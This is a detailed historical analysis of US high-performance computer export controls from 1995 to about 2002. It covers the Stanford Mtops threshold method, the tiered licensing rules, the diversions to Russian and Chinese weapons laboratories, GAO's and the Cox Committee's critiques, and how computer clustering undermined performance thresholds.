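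The two-year period is less well supported. A workstation model often made 70 to 90 percent of its lifetime sales in its first two years, and Goodman and colleagues conceded that some models might be uncontrollable after only one. They also didn't estimate the cost of tracking the machines, although "tolerable cost" was part of their definition. Outsiders could not check all of the sales data either. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told senators in 1998 that companies had given the researchers information in confidence, which the researchers could not publish (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999).

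A computer could be uncontrollable even if buyers still faced some obstacles. Controls can work by delaying a purchase, raising its price, increasing the risk of detection and cutting the buyer off from the manufacturer's support. But the new multiprocessor workstations cost relatively little and ran for years with hardly any support, so a buyer who evaded the rules would face few of these obstacles.

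Many people in industry argued that the lower bound for a threshold should be the combined power of ordinary workstations on a network, since nobody could control those. Goodman and colleagues agreed that such clusters were uncontrollable but did not use them to set the bound, because networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a single machine. They cited an experiment in which researchers ran a weather model on up to 16 IBM workstations of about 40 Mtops each. The ratings add up to 640 Mtops, but the cluster ran four times slower than a single Cray processor of 500 Mtops, and adding workstations beyond eight helped little. Clusters did well on problems that divide into independent pieces, such as codebreaking. Excluding clusters from the lower bound was reasonable in 1995, but it depended on networks staying slow.

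### Measuring what the applications need

The upper bound was harder to establish. The researchers had about three months, from late April to late July 1995, and spent much of that time on visits and interviews. They also drew on company data, published literature, and a Defense Department database of roughly 700 military applications. The database recorded which computers people were using and which ones they wanted, but not the least powerful computer that would be sufficient.

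To find this out, the researchers asked scientists and engineers in person, though they had time to do so for only a small fraction of the applications. They then looked up the Mtops rating of the machine each person named. People found the question strange, since most of them thought their present computer was barely adequate. The answer often depended on how soon the result was needed. If an agency must break a code within 24 hours, a machine that takes much longer is of little use. Other projects could use a slower computer if they accepted a longer schedule.

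| Application | Computer in use (Mtops) | Least that would do (Mtops) |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the F-117A stealth aircraft | 189 | 0.8 |
| Designing a candidate for a new joint strike aircraft | 4,864 | 3,485 |
| Tracking cruise missiles by infrared from a ship | 8,980 (development) | about 7,400 |
| Modeling sound in shallow water to find submarines | 21,125 | 8,000 to 9,600 |
| Military weather forecasts at 45 km resolution | 10,625 | more than 10,000 |

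The computer used for a design could be far more powerful than the one needed. Lockheed designed the F-117A on an IBM mainframe, but the company's senior scientists thought a machine with less than a two-hundredth of the power would just have met their requirements. Estimates of the power needed could also be inconsistent. Goodman and colleagues wrote that the same mainframe could probably have been used for the later F-22 fighter at greater expense, but then wrote that less capable equipment could not have run the F-22's simulations at all.

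The study's figures came from American practice, and scientists who have only weak computers may find cleverer methods. For both reasons, the true minimum for a foreign military could be lower than the study's. If so, more applications were already beyond the reach of export controls than the study showed.

Even so, the results overturned much of the traditional case for the controls. During the Cold War, the uses officials had cited most often were nuclear weapons design and codebreaking. Designing a first-generation nuclear weapon took less than 1,500 Mtops, while more advanced designs took at least that much, as well as data from real nuclear tests. Goodman and colleagues thought that controls might still slow the improvement of existing arsenals. They dropped codebreaking as a justification because the work divides so easily among ordinary machines.

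More than two-thirds of the conventional weapons projects with usable data also fell below the lower bound. The demanding applications were mostly in military operations, such as processing radar images on board an aircraft or detecting an incoming missile. These applications need immediate results from a computer that fits on the ship or plane, so a room full of networked workstations is no substitute. Virtually all of those the researchers examined needed at least 7,000 Mtops, and most needed more than 10,000.

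### Choosing a number in 1995

Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Their more exact figures were 4,200 for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997. Above the 1995 bound, one cluster of important applications began at about 7,000 Mtops and another at about 10,000.

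By this measure, the threshold then in force, 1,500 Mtops, was far too low. Every machine between 1,500 and 4,200 Mtops required safeguards that a determined buyer could get around. At least 250 computers installed around the world were more powerful than the lower bound, so there were still machines to control.

A valid threshold for mid-1995 could therefore be anywhere from 4,200 to just under 7,000 Mtops. Officials who wanted to control everything they could would choose the bottom of that range. But a threshold of 4,200 would be out of date in 1996, when the lower bound was due to reach 4,800. It might still be used to trigger a closer look at individual sales.

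Officials who cared only about protecting applications would choose a level just below 7,000. Few applications had requirements between 4,000 and 7,000, so they would give up very little, and the threshold would remain valid through 1996. In 1997 the lower bound would rise above it. Officials would then lose some of the applications in the 7,000 cluster and have to repeat the calculation with those remaining above 7,600.

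The other option was to weigh security against sales, which could justify setting the threshold above the upper bound. If only a few applications lie just above the lower bound but the market for computers at that level is large, the government might decide that the extra sales are worth more than protecting those applications. The best threshold is then above the performance levels at which many computers are sold and below the levels that many applications require. There may be no such threshold.

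Goodman and colleagues described this approach as an ideal and did not carry it out in full, but their figures support a fairly clear conclusion for 1995. Manufacturers had sold only several tens of machines at around 7,000 Mtops worldwide, at several million dollars each. Raising the threshold from 7,000 to 10,000 would have gained American companies few sales at first, but it would have ended controls on the computers needed for submarine detection research, radar imaging and shipboard missile tracking. Going above 10,000 would also have ended controls on those needed for military weather forecasting. The potential harm to security therefore probably outweighed the commercial gain.

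That balance would not last, because machines of this power were likely to cost less than a million dollars within one to three years, and demand would grow as the price fell. Past sales are also an imperfect guide to the sales that a control prevents, because some customers may be waiting for the price to fall or the control to be lifted.

The result depends on the two-year rule. If products become uncontrollable after one year, the 7,600-Mtops bound applies in 1996 instead of 1997. Goodman and colleagues thought that a threshold of 7,000 Mtops would probably last through 1996 even under a one-year rule, but this is hard to reconcile with their own projections.

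They advised officials to choose a level near one bound or the other, depending on how cautious the officials wanted to be, rather than recommending a single figure. They also advised repeating the exercise at least once a year. Updating the lower bound would take little work, since most of the information was in company brochures, trade publications and a public list of the world's 500 most powerful computers. Reviewing the applications would take more work, but they changed more slowly.

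### When no threshold is valid

The method can also show that no threshold is worth having. This happens in three situations, in each of which one of the premises fails.

Uncontrollable computers may become powerful enough for every application of concern, leaving nothing above the lower bound to protect. New applications that need more computing power could prevent this. But if military budgets lead program managers to choose cheap commercial machines over the most powerful ones available, the more demanding versions of their problems may never come into use.

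A second, political possibility is that the countries able to use the computers stop being a threat, while those that remain a threat lack the skills to use them.

Finally, the gap between the most powerful uncontrollable computer and the most powerful computer of any kind may close. This would happen if the industry stopped building large specialized computers and sold standard parts that customers could join into systems of any size. A government cannot set a threshold that separates controllable computers from uncontrollable ones if the powerful ones are made of the same parts as the rest.

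None of these had happened by 1995. But the method sets a low standard for keeping a control, because one demanding application and one capable adversary are enough to make a threshold valid. The upper bound also depends only on the applications that remain, so a threshold could pass every year while protecting fewer and fewer of them. Goodman and colleagues concluded that the premises held but that the policy was becoming less effective. They guessed that most military applications would be possible on uncontrollable machines before the end of the decade, if they were not already.

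The lower bound also does not take account of danger. If a computer is uncontrollable, the method accepts the loss of control over it, whatever an enemy could do with the machine. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that an adversary would almost inevitably use an American-made computer against American citizens some day. The reasoning is sound if the machine really is uncontrollable, but it depends heavily on that judgment, which rested on a loose definition and partly on confidential data.

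As a remedy, they proposed keeping a list of the specific applications that justified the controls, with an assessment of each one's importance. Officials would remove an application once someone showed that uncontrollable machines could do the job at a comparable cost. An application would stay on the list if those machines could do the job only with great effort and uncertainty, since the control would still provide an advantage. They suggested that those who wanted looser controls should bear some of the burden of proof. If no applications remained on the list, the controls would no longer have a basis.

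### The 1998 follow-up

Three years later, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer applied the same method in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998). They kept the three premises and asked whether these still held and what range of thresholds would satisfy them. Most of the new work was on applications, where the earlier study had been weakest. In *HPC Report*, a mailing-list post announcing a transcription of the new study, Young (1998) described it as 221 pages long, with short accounts of about 200 projects and the computing power they used.

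When the Bureau of Export Administration announced the new study, it called the old one a success. It said in its release that the 1995 team had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 Mtops would be widely available by 1997. This was a weak test of the team's forecasting, because in 1995 the team had already considered machines of twice that power uncontrollable. The team's more important prediction was about 7,500 Mtops by 1997.

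Sales figures that Reinsch gave the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs in September 1998 are a better check on the forecast. Companies had sold thousands of computers rated between 1,000 and 5,000 Mtops, a few thousand between 5,000 and 10,000, and some hundreds above 10,000. A few thousand units is within the range where manufacturers had said tracking becomes difficult, so the forecast looks roughly right. The figures do not show how many of these machines had reached countries of concern, or how hard it was to get them there.

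In 1998 the researchers also paid more attention to how a machine's design affects export control. Performance alone was a poor guide because two computers with the same rating could differ in how much help they needed from the manufacturer and how far a customer could expand them. The Bureau of Export Administration highlighted dependence on vendor support, the variety of computer architectures and scalability, meaning the ability to add processors. It also noted that buyers could now get new and used high-performance machines by mail order.

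The most practical proposal dealt with upgrades. Officials rated computers as configured at the factory. Reinsch told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that a customer could buy a system rated below 2,000 or even 1,000 Mtops, which needed no license, and expand it to 5,000 or 6,000. GAO explained that under the new proposal, officials would review each machine at the highest level it could reach. A computer shipped at 1,000 Mtops but expandable to 6,000 would count as a 6,000-Mtops computer, and the exporter would need a license if the threshold was below 6,000.

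This corrected a mismatch in the 1995 approach. The researchers had set the lower bound by looking at what machines such as the CS6400 could become, while licensing officers looked at what the customer had ordered. With both using the highest configuration, a buyer could no longer avoid the threshold by ordering a small configuration and expanding it later. However, many customers never expand their computers, and some of their purchases would now need licenses unless the threshold also rose. The problem was also largely theoretical. When GAO asked agencies about violations, they gave it no evidence that any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American machine.

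The overall conclusion was more pessimistic than in 1995. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer found that hardware controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past." There were plenty of military applications, but they had trouble finding one that strongly met all three premises: the application was extremely important, a country of concern was likely to pursue it effectively, and the lack of a controllable computer would severely hold that country back. An application might easily meet one or two. The most advanced acoustic research, for example, needs enormous computing power, but few countries have the expertise to use the results.

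A later review published by the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that military applications occurred across a range of Mtops levels and that the security agencies had found "no definitive line" separating one level of computing power from another. The 1995 method had relied on gaps between clusters of applications to show where a threshold would do the least harm. Without such gaps, every increase in the threshold gives up control over computers with some military use, and officials can no longer use the upper bound to decide where to stop.

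## The four-tier rule, diverted machines and the dispute over evidence, 1996 to 1999

President Clinton announced new computer thresholds in October 1995, and the Commerce Department put them into effect in January 1996. The old rules had centered on a supercomputer threshold of 1,500 Mtops. The new ones sorted countries into four tiers and gave each tier its own thresholds, according to GAO's 1998 report on the decision.

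| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico and Australia | At no performance level |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Southeast Asia, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 Mtops |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Vietnam and all of the Middle East not in tier 4 | Above 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers; from 2,000 Mtops for military buyers and weapons programs |
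| 4 | Iraq, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan and Syria | From 6 Mtops for Sudan and Syria and at any level for the rest, with refusal expected |

Officials placed each country in a tier based on its weapons programs, its own export controls, its membership in nonproliferation agreements, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions against it and its licensing history. A separate rule let the government block the sale of a computer of any speed to a project that might spread weapons of mass destruction.

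In tier 3, the need for a license depended on the buyer as well as the machine. A company could ship a 5,000-Mtops computer to a Chinese university without a license, but needed one to ship the same computer to a Chinese missile institute. The company had to work out which kind of buyer it had, and keep records of every sale of 2,000 Mtops or more. This dependence on the buyer also made violations harder to prove. Before 1996, shipping a computer above the threshold to any country but Japan without a license was a violation in itself. Under the new rule, the government had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was military.

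The 7,000 and 10,000 Mtops levels matched the two clusters of military applications in the 1995 Stanford study, which had also forecast that computers of about 7,000 Mtops would be uncontrollable by 1997. The 2,000 level for military buyers had no such source. Officials told GAO's witnesses at the Senate hearing only that the agencies had wanted to be conservative and that nobody had kept minutes of their meetings. By the Stanford study's reasoning, a threshold of 2,000 was futile because computers of up to 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops were already uncontrollable. The threshold is easier to defend as a ban on knowingly supplying a weapons laboratory, even if the laboratory could get such computers by other means.

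### Fewer licenses and more exports

License applications to the Commerce Department for high-performance computer exports fell from 459 in fiscal 1995 to 125 in fiscal 1997, and approvals fell from 395 to 42. The old system had seldom refused a sale outright. In 1995 Commerce denied one application, and another 63 ended without a decision. But officials had seen each sale before the computer left the country. After 1996 they no longer saw most of them, because almost 96 percent of exports in the next two years needed no license.

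Exports rose from 301 machines in fiscal 1995 to 3,330 in fiscal 1997, even though the 1995 count included machines down to 1,500 Mtops and the 1997 count started at 2,000. GAO cautioned that the new rule might not explain the whole change. Computers were getting faster each year, so a growing number of ordinary models would have crossed 2,000 Mtops under any rule.

Most of the computers went to allies. Between January 1996 and September 1997, tier 1 countries bought 72 percent of the 3,967 computers exported, and tier 3 countries bought 220, or about 5.5 percent. China received 77, Israel 48, Russia 28 and India 19. Exporters shipped all of the computers for China and India without individual licenses, so they had treated every buyer there as civilian. Those sent to China averaged about 3,100 Mtops. Hong Kong bought another 82 in fiscal 1996 and 1997 and stayed in tier 2 after Britain returned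 it to China in July 1997.

### The computers in Russia and China

*U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston 1998) recounts that the administration refused Hewlett-Packard and IBM licenses to sell computers to Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy. The first known diversion came to light in February 1997, when the minister, Viktor Mikhailov, boasted that his ministry had obtained several American machines anyway. Silicon Graphics had sold them without a license, and they were for Chelyabinsk-70, a nuclear weapons laboratory. Press reports rated them at about 4,500 Mtops, which was below the civilian threshold but more than twice the military one.

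The head of Silicon Graphics said that Russian officials had described the work as environmental science, and that the company had not known its customer, the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, was the weapons laboratory under another name. But the Commerce Department had listed the institute as a nuclear weapons design facility in a 1995 directory for exporters, and the institute described its work on nuclear explosives on its own website. Gary Milhollin, a critic of the looser controls, told Congress that the new rules were a "dishonor system" in which exporters profited by not looking into their customers.

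On July 31, 1998, the Justice Department announced that an IBM subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd., had pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking export laws and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The subsidiary had sold computers to Arzamas-16, another Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. GAO counted 17 computers sent illegally to a Russian weapons laboratory, while other accounts give 16.

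In the Chinese case, a Hong Kong reseller sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a scientific institute in China in December 1996. Before delivery, the computer was resold to the Changsha Science and Technology Institute, which the reseller described to Sun as a place of education. After a Commerce official made inquiries, China's trade ministry first denied that the Changsha institute had military ties. It later said that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was a company belonging to the commission in charge of China's defense industry. Sun got the computer back in November 1997.

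All of these buyers were military, so the sales needed licenses under both the old rule and the 1996 rule, but the government no longer checked the exporter's judgment before shipment. Hewlett-Packard's failed application suggests that such a check could identify military buyers, since officials recognized the Russian ministry as a weapons customer as soon as a company asked. Silicon Graphics could have found out for itself that its buyer was military. Sun's buyer was harder to identify because the paperwork was false and the sale went through a reseller in another country.

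### Notice before shipment

Congress restored part of the government's review in the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998, which became law on November 18, 1997. The act did three things for computers above 2,000 Mtops going to tier 3:

- Exporters had to notify Commerce of every planned sale, including sales to civilian buyers.
- Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had ten days to object. If any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a license.
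- Commerce had to carry out a post-shipment verification of every machine exported, which meant visiting it to check that it was where the exporter had said it would be.

Congress imposed these duties in reaction to the Russian and Chinese sales. The Congressional Research Service report by McLoughlin and Fergusson implies that the duties grew out of the findings of the Cox Committee, a House select committee on technology transfers to China, but the House did not create that committee until June 1998, seven months after the act became law.

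In September 1998 William Reinsch of Commerce told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that agencies were objecting to about 15 or 16 percent of the notices. Commerce returned most of the resulting license applications because it lacked enough information to process them, and many companies did not reapply. Reinsch could not say whether the rule had prevented those sales or whether they would have fallen through anyway. When GAO asked exporters, none offered evidence of a sale lost because of the notice requirement.

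A later GAO report found that most of 938 proposed exports had gone ahead without a license. Most of the buyers may have been harmless, but the review could only catch those the agencies already knew something about. A November 1998 Defense Department study acknowledged that reviewers assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information on it, which means a front company with no record would pass.

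### What a verification visit could establish

A visiting official could see whether a computer was in the right building, and so would notice if it had been moved, for example to a weapons laboratory. But the official usually could not tell what the computer had been calculating. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily hide this, and that the embassy staff who made most of the visits had no training in computers. An expert could learn more from the machine's internal records, but the work would be slow, expensive and intrusive.

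Licenses for the most powerful machines could carry stricter conditions, such as limits on who could use the computer, inspection of its logs or electronic monitoring from abroad. In practice Commerce left these to the exporter. Its officials said they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring.

Some governments would not admit American inspectors. Britain, France and Germany did the checks themselves and passed on the results. China refused all visits until a June 1998 agreement, whose terms the Cox Committee found "wholly inadequate." China treated American requests as non-binding, expected one of its own ministries to run each check, and allowed none more than six months after a computer arrived. Machines shipped before the agreement were exempt. By mid-November 1998, inspectors had completed one computer check in China.

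Reinsch defended the visits but objected to the requirement to make all of them. He told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that sending someone abroad for six weeks to check 20 machines cost $30,000 to $40,000, and that the manufacturer's engineers had often serviced the same machine a few weeks earlier. He wanted to concentrate on suspicious buyers. By then his staff had made about 66 visits in tier 3 countries, and all but one had turned out well.

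GAO later reported that Commerce had completed 104 of the 390 required checks on computers exported in fiscal 1998, all with favorable results. A check still under way had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. Nearly two-thirds of the 286 machines not yet verified were in China, so the favorable results came disproportionately from places where inspectors could get access.

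### The dispute over the evidence

In two reports published on September 16, 1998, GAO examined whether the executive branch had good grounds for the thresholds it chose, but did not say what they should have been. It found two main faults in the Stanford study on which the decision rested. The researchers had not shown with data that computers below 7,000 Mtops were uncontrollable, and they had not assessed what countries such as China could do with these computers, although their instructions required it.

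The Defense Department replied that the Stanford study was one of many inputs. When GAO asked to see the others, it received an intelligence ranking of countries by their general record on weapons proliferation and a technical study of linking computers. Officials also mentioned an internet search and a Defense review of military applications, but nobody had kept the search results or could produce a separate document for the review. The National Security Council declined to meet GAO's staff. None of the material GAO saw examined how a particular country might use the computers.

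There is a good defense of the study on that second fault. Goodman said that the American government did not collect the necessary information systematically, and GAO's Harold Johnson agreed at the hearing that only the government could have supplied it. The criticism applies more to the officials who went ahead without an assessment. The Pentagon's former head of counterproliferation policy told GAO that his department had not made one because nobody had asked it to. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories already had information on how foreign weapons designers could use such computers, but the officials setting the thresholds did not obtain it. Reinsch said that the thresholds Clinton adopted were the ones the Defense Department had proposed. The department insisted that it had taken the risks into account, but it gave GAO no document showing how it had weighed them.

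GAO told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that the authors considered their information sufficient for their theoretical approach, though they had no count of the machines installed at each performance level. They were less confident about their definition of "uncontrollable" and conceded that they had not fully met its terms. Senator Thad Cochran said the definition was weak because it depended on how much cost people would tolerate. Johnson agreed that if the government decided to spend nothing, any computer would count as uncontrollable.

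GAO also tested for foreign availability, and its evidence on this point was fairly strong. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated sales abroad. Only three Japanese firms competed with them worldwide. Two had sold nothing to tier 3 countries, and GAO could not tell whether the third, Fujitsu, had done so because it reported its sales by region. One German company had made a few sales of machines above 2,000 Mtops to tier 3 countries, and a British one had never sold outside the European Union. Japan, Germany and Britain all had export controls similar to the American ones.

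Tier 3 countries could not easily supply themselves either. The Chinese Galaxy and Dawning computers probably ran at about 2,500 Mtops, and India's Param at about 2,000. American officials could not confirm China's claim that its newest Galaxy ran at 13,000. An Energy Department official said Russia had never built a machine faster than 2,000. The Chinese and Indian computers also depended on American technology. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign sources without restriction.

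Commerce replied that foreign availability was an outdated "Cold War concept." Reinsch later told senators that he meant this only for computers. He accepted GAO's finding under the legal definition, but called it "the right answer to the wrong question." Commerce asked instead whether a license requirement could still keep the machines from a determined buyer, and Reinsch thought it could not for machines below about 10,000 Mtops.

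To support his case, he showed the hearing an IBM chip smaller than a fingernail that would run at well over 2,000 Mtops on its own and was due to appear in IBM's products within about 15 months. His staff had also found dealers in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering computers above 2,000 Mtops on the internet. He argued that once American companies could sell freely to Europe, the only way to stop a computer from being passed on to other countries would be to restrict sales to allies as well.

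GAO's own inquiries supported part of this. German and British officials said they did not enforce American rules on the re-export of American computers that had been sold without a license. GAO could not establish whether any machines had been improperly re-exported from tier 1 countries. Re-export was therefore a plausible way around the controls, but neither side knew how much it was used.

GAO answered that the threats to American security had changed but remained, and that foreign availability was still in the law. It also pointed out that Commerce had told Congress in March 1998 that the key to effective controls was setting them above the level of foreign availability. GAO agreed that computers became harder to control as their numbers grew, but said that calling them uncontrollable required data, an estimate of the cost of enforcement, and a comparison with alternatives, such as modifying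 machines so that buyers could not upgrade them.

Reinsch replied that the sales predicted in the 1995 study had since taken place, and that they supplied the data. But those sales do not show that the government was unable to keep the machines from particular buyers. Many took place under the relaxed rule, and nearly three-quarters of the exported machines went to tier 1 countries, where a license had never been the main obstacle to a weapons program.

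Both sides also treated the legal test as harder to meet than it was. Reinsch said it required a foreign industry able to compete with IBM, while a Chinese weapons program might need only "four or five, or maybe ten" computers. GAO similarly compared the output of tier 3 countries with that of the main supplier countries. But sufficient quantity depends on the controlled country's military needs, so ten computers were enough if they would meet those needs. The machines also had to match American ones in quality, and on GAO's evidence those made in China, India and Russia did not.

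GAO therefore soundly concluded that tier 3 countries mostly had no other supplier, so American controls could still affect what they obtained. Commerce was asking whether those controls would work in practice, and it had a reasonable argument but no measurements. It would have needed to know how long a license requirement would delay a weapons program, how much that delay was worth, and what the requirement would cost American companies.

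William Reinsch of the Commerce Department said that computers were not a "choke point" for weapons production, because the United States had built its existing tanks, aircraft and missiles with computers rated below 1,000 Mtops. He also said that American computer companies earned about half their revenue abroad and less than 10 percent from the military, so the Pentagon depended on exports to pay for the research behind its own equipment. GAO replied that "choke point" was not a legal standard, and that the Defense Department itself listed high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare. The two positions on weapons are compatible, since a faster computer can improve a weapon that a country could have built without it.

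### Which nuclear programs stood to gain

The Energy Department completed the first country-by-country assessment in June 1998, two and a half years after the thresholds changed. It covered only nuclear weapons. The department found that the benefit of a faster computer depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on how much good test data the country had.

China stood to gain most, especially if a ban on nuclear testing held. It had advanced weapons and some test data but had conducted far fewer tests than the United States or Russia, so computing could replace some of the tests it would no longer conduct. India and Pakistan had exploded nuclear devices in May 1998, and GAO reported the department's view that data from those tests might let them make better use of computers rated at 1,000 to 4,000 Mtops. Russia would gain less because it had already tested so much, though the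 computers could raise its confidence in its stockpile. A country building its first simple bomb could do the work on personal computers.

These findings weaken both simple positions. Reinsch was right that nobody needed a supercomputer to design a basic nuclear weapon, so a threshold could not stop a country just starting a weapons program. But the countries that could benefit from faster computers were in tier 3, and the performance range identified as useful to India and Pakistan was entirely below the civilian threshold. Part of it was below the military threshold too, so even a perfectly enforced rule would have allowed some useful machines through. Reinsch told GAO through his department that opinion within the Energy Department was divided, but GAO found no dissent in the official study.

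At the hearing, Senator Fred Thompson said that computers between 2,000 and 5,000 Mtops, which American companies had sold to both China and India, were in the range that could affect the Chinese program most. The findings GAO quoted gave no range for China. The omission matters because China's hardest problem, simulating aging or altered warheads without tests, needs far more computing power.

### The Cox Committee

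The House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, a California Republican, released the public version of its report in May 1999. The committee was much more alarmed about China than Commerce had been. It judged that China was using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, and that Chinese organizations developing missiles, submarines, aircraft and military communications had obtained American machines. It warned that the computers might help China exploit weapons designs that the committee believed China had stolen from the United States.

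The committee also admitted that there was limited information on how China was using the computers for military purposes. Its evidence was strongest on who had bought them and what such machines could do. With so few inspections, it largely had to infer what the buyers had done with them.

The committee estimated that China might have received 603 American computers above 2,000 Mtops since 1996. This figure is best read as an upper limit because it included 434 machines that exporters had told Commerce they planned to sell in the first nine months of 1998, and Reinsch had told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that such sales often fell through. About three-quarters of the machines were below 4,000 Mtops.

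The committee's technical findings were more measured than its warnings. To assess major changes to a warhead without testing, China would need to model a nuclear explosion in three dimensions, which required a computer of at least a million Mtops. The most powerful American machines licensed for China by 1998 ran at little more than 10,000 Mtops, about a hundredth of that. Computers between 2,000 and 10,000 Mtops were useful for simpler two-dimensional models, but the committee could not say how useful.

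It repeated GAO's criticisms of the Stanford study and agreed that China had no real supercomputer industry of its own. But China could assemble a machine of about 10,000 Mtops, above the 7,000-Mtops civilian threshold, from American microprocessors that were already on general sale.

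## Faster increases, clustered machines and the end of Mtops, 1999 to 2006

Two months after the Cox Committee published its warnings about China in May 1999, President Clinton raised the tier 3 thresholds for the first time since 1996. He and President Bush raised them four more times by January 2002. For each increase, the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998 required the President to report to Congress on the extent to which other countries could supply computers between the old and new thresholds, all the military uses of such computers, and the effect of those uses on American security.

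| Announced | Civilian buyers (Mtops) | Military buyers (Mtops) | Increase for civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995, in force January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

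The August 2000 and January 2001 entries match Commerce's record in *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of its annual report on export controls. Commerce published the 85,000 Mtops rule on January 19, 2001, Clinton's last full day in office. The August 2000 change had abolished the separate threshold for military buyers. After that, a Chinese army laboratory could buy without a license any computer that a Chinese bank could, though sales to weapons of mass destruction programs still required one.

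In a statement printed in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *High Performance Computer Export Controls* (2001), Senator Fred Thompson complained that the threshold had risen more than 40-fold within 12 months. He was comparing the old threshold for military buyers, 2,000 Mtops, with the new one shared by military and civilian buyers, 85,000 Mtops. The threshold for civilian buyers rose about sevenfold over the same period.

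Between January 1996 and January 2002 the civilian threshold rose about 27-fold, doubling every 15 months on average. But it did not change for the first three and a half years. From July 1999 to January 2002 it doubled every seven or eight months.

Chips improved more slowly than the thresholds rose. According to figures manufacturers gave GAO, Intel's Pentium III rated 1,710 Mtops in October 1999, and the fastest chip then on sale, from Motorola, rated 2,469. McLoughlin and Fergusson put Intel's Itanium at 6,500 in January 2002. Chip ratings therefore doubled every 14 to 19 months, depending on which 1999 chip is the starting point. The thresholds rose faster because officials also used a larger machine as the reference. The 1999 threshold matched a computer with eight processors of 1,750 Mtops each, and the 2002 threshold matched one with 32 processors of 6,500 each. Faster chips raised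 the threshold by a factor of 3.7, and the larger number of them raised it by a factor of about four.

### Thresholds for machines not yet on sale

Commerce and Defense officials told GAO that they had chosen the 12,300 Mtops threshold to fit a computer with eight Intel processors, due in mid-2000. They chose the August 2000 threshold the same way, setting it just above the 26,000 Mtops of an eight-processor machine due in early 2001.

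Both departments said they had relied on the Stanford studies' account of controllability. Under the 1995 study's rule of thumb, a computer became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped. But the 1999 threshold removed controls on the computer it was based on about a year before that computer went on sale.

Officials argued that sales would soon be too large to police. Defense said that manufacturers would produce millions of four- and eight-processor computers, but an industry study that both departments had used forecast sales in 2000 of about 550,000 four-processor machines and fewer than 200,000 with eight. GAO thought this was one sign that the machines might be controllable, which is doubtful because manufacturers had said that at most several thousand units could be tracked. GAO's point about upgrades was stronger, because three of the largest sellers said that customers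 had to return to the company for modifications before adding a Pentium III, so a buyer could not expand a small machine without the seller's help.

The 2002 increase relied on an even weaker forecast. In August 2001 the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports (CCRE), an alliance of American computer companies and trade associations, wrote to ask for a higher threshold. In the President's report that December, officials predicted that servers with 32 Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002, and they named ten manufacturers. The new threshold was 190,000 Mtops, close to the rating such a server would have.

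GAO contacted all ten companies. In May 2002 only Unisys, whose director of government affairs co-chaired CCRE, was making the machine. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans to because they saw little software or demand for such powerful servers. A market research firm had no record of anyone shipping one in the first quarter of 2002.

Commerce had done no foreign availability assessment. Its officials said industry had made its case informally, and senior officials added that the department lacked the resources. Foreign availability would have been hard to establish because, although five of the ten companies were foreign, all ten were expected to build their servers around an American processor. In *High Performance Computers*, Commerce wrote that thresholds should sit just above what risky buyers could get "from non-U.S. sources as a result of widespread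 availability." That phrase conflates foreign availability with worldwide availability.

Industry representatives told Defense officials that foreign competitors would capture the Chinese market if the threshold stayed the same. Figures from 2001 give this claim little support. Commerce received 16 applications that year to export computers of 85,000 Mtops or more and approved 15, including six for China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India in 2001, according to the Defense Department.

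Commerce conceded to GAO that the market might have developed more slowly than expected, but argued that the finished servers mattered less than the mass production of the Itanium chip, because buyers could link smaller computers together.

### How clustering got around the threshold

A cluster is a group of ordinary computers that work together on one problem. Building one takes four steps:

1. Buy commercial workstations or personal computers, each below the threshold.
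2. Connect them with ordinary network switches and interface cards.
3. Install system software that lets them work as one system. Some of it, such as the Linux operating system, is free on the internet.
4. Adapt the program so that each computer handles one part of the problem and exchanges results with the others.

No single machine in the cluster needs a license, and the CTP formula gave the cluster no combined rating.

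Suppose a weather program divides a map into 32 strips, and one computer needs a second to advance one strip by one time step. That computer needs 32 seconds to advance the whole map. A cluster of 32 computers can advance all the strips in one second, but neighboring computers must then exchange the values along the edges of their strips. If the exchange takes two seconds, each step takes three, and the cluster is about 11 times as fast as one computer instead of 32 times. Codebreaking requires almost no such exchanges, so a cluster loses much less speed on it.

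In 1995 the Stanford researchers left clusters out of their lower bound because networks were so slow. That reason had weakened by February 2000, when analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that commercial clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost.

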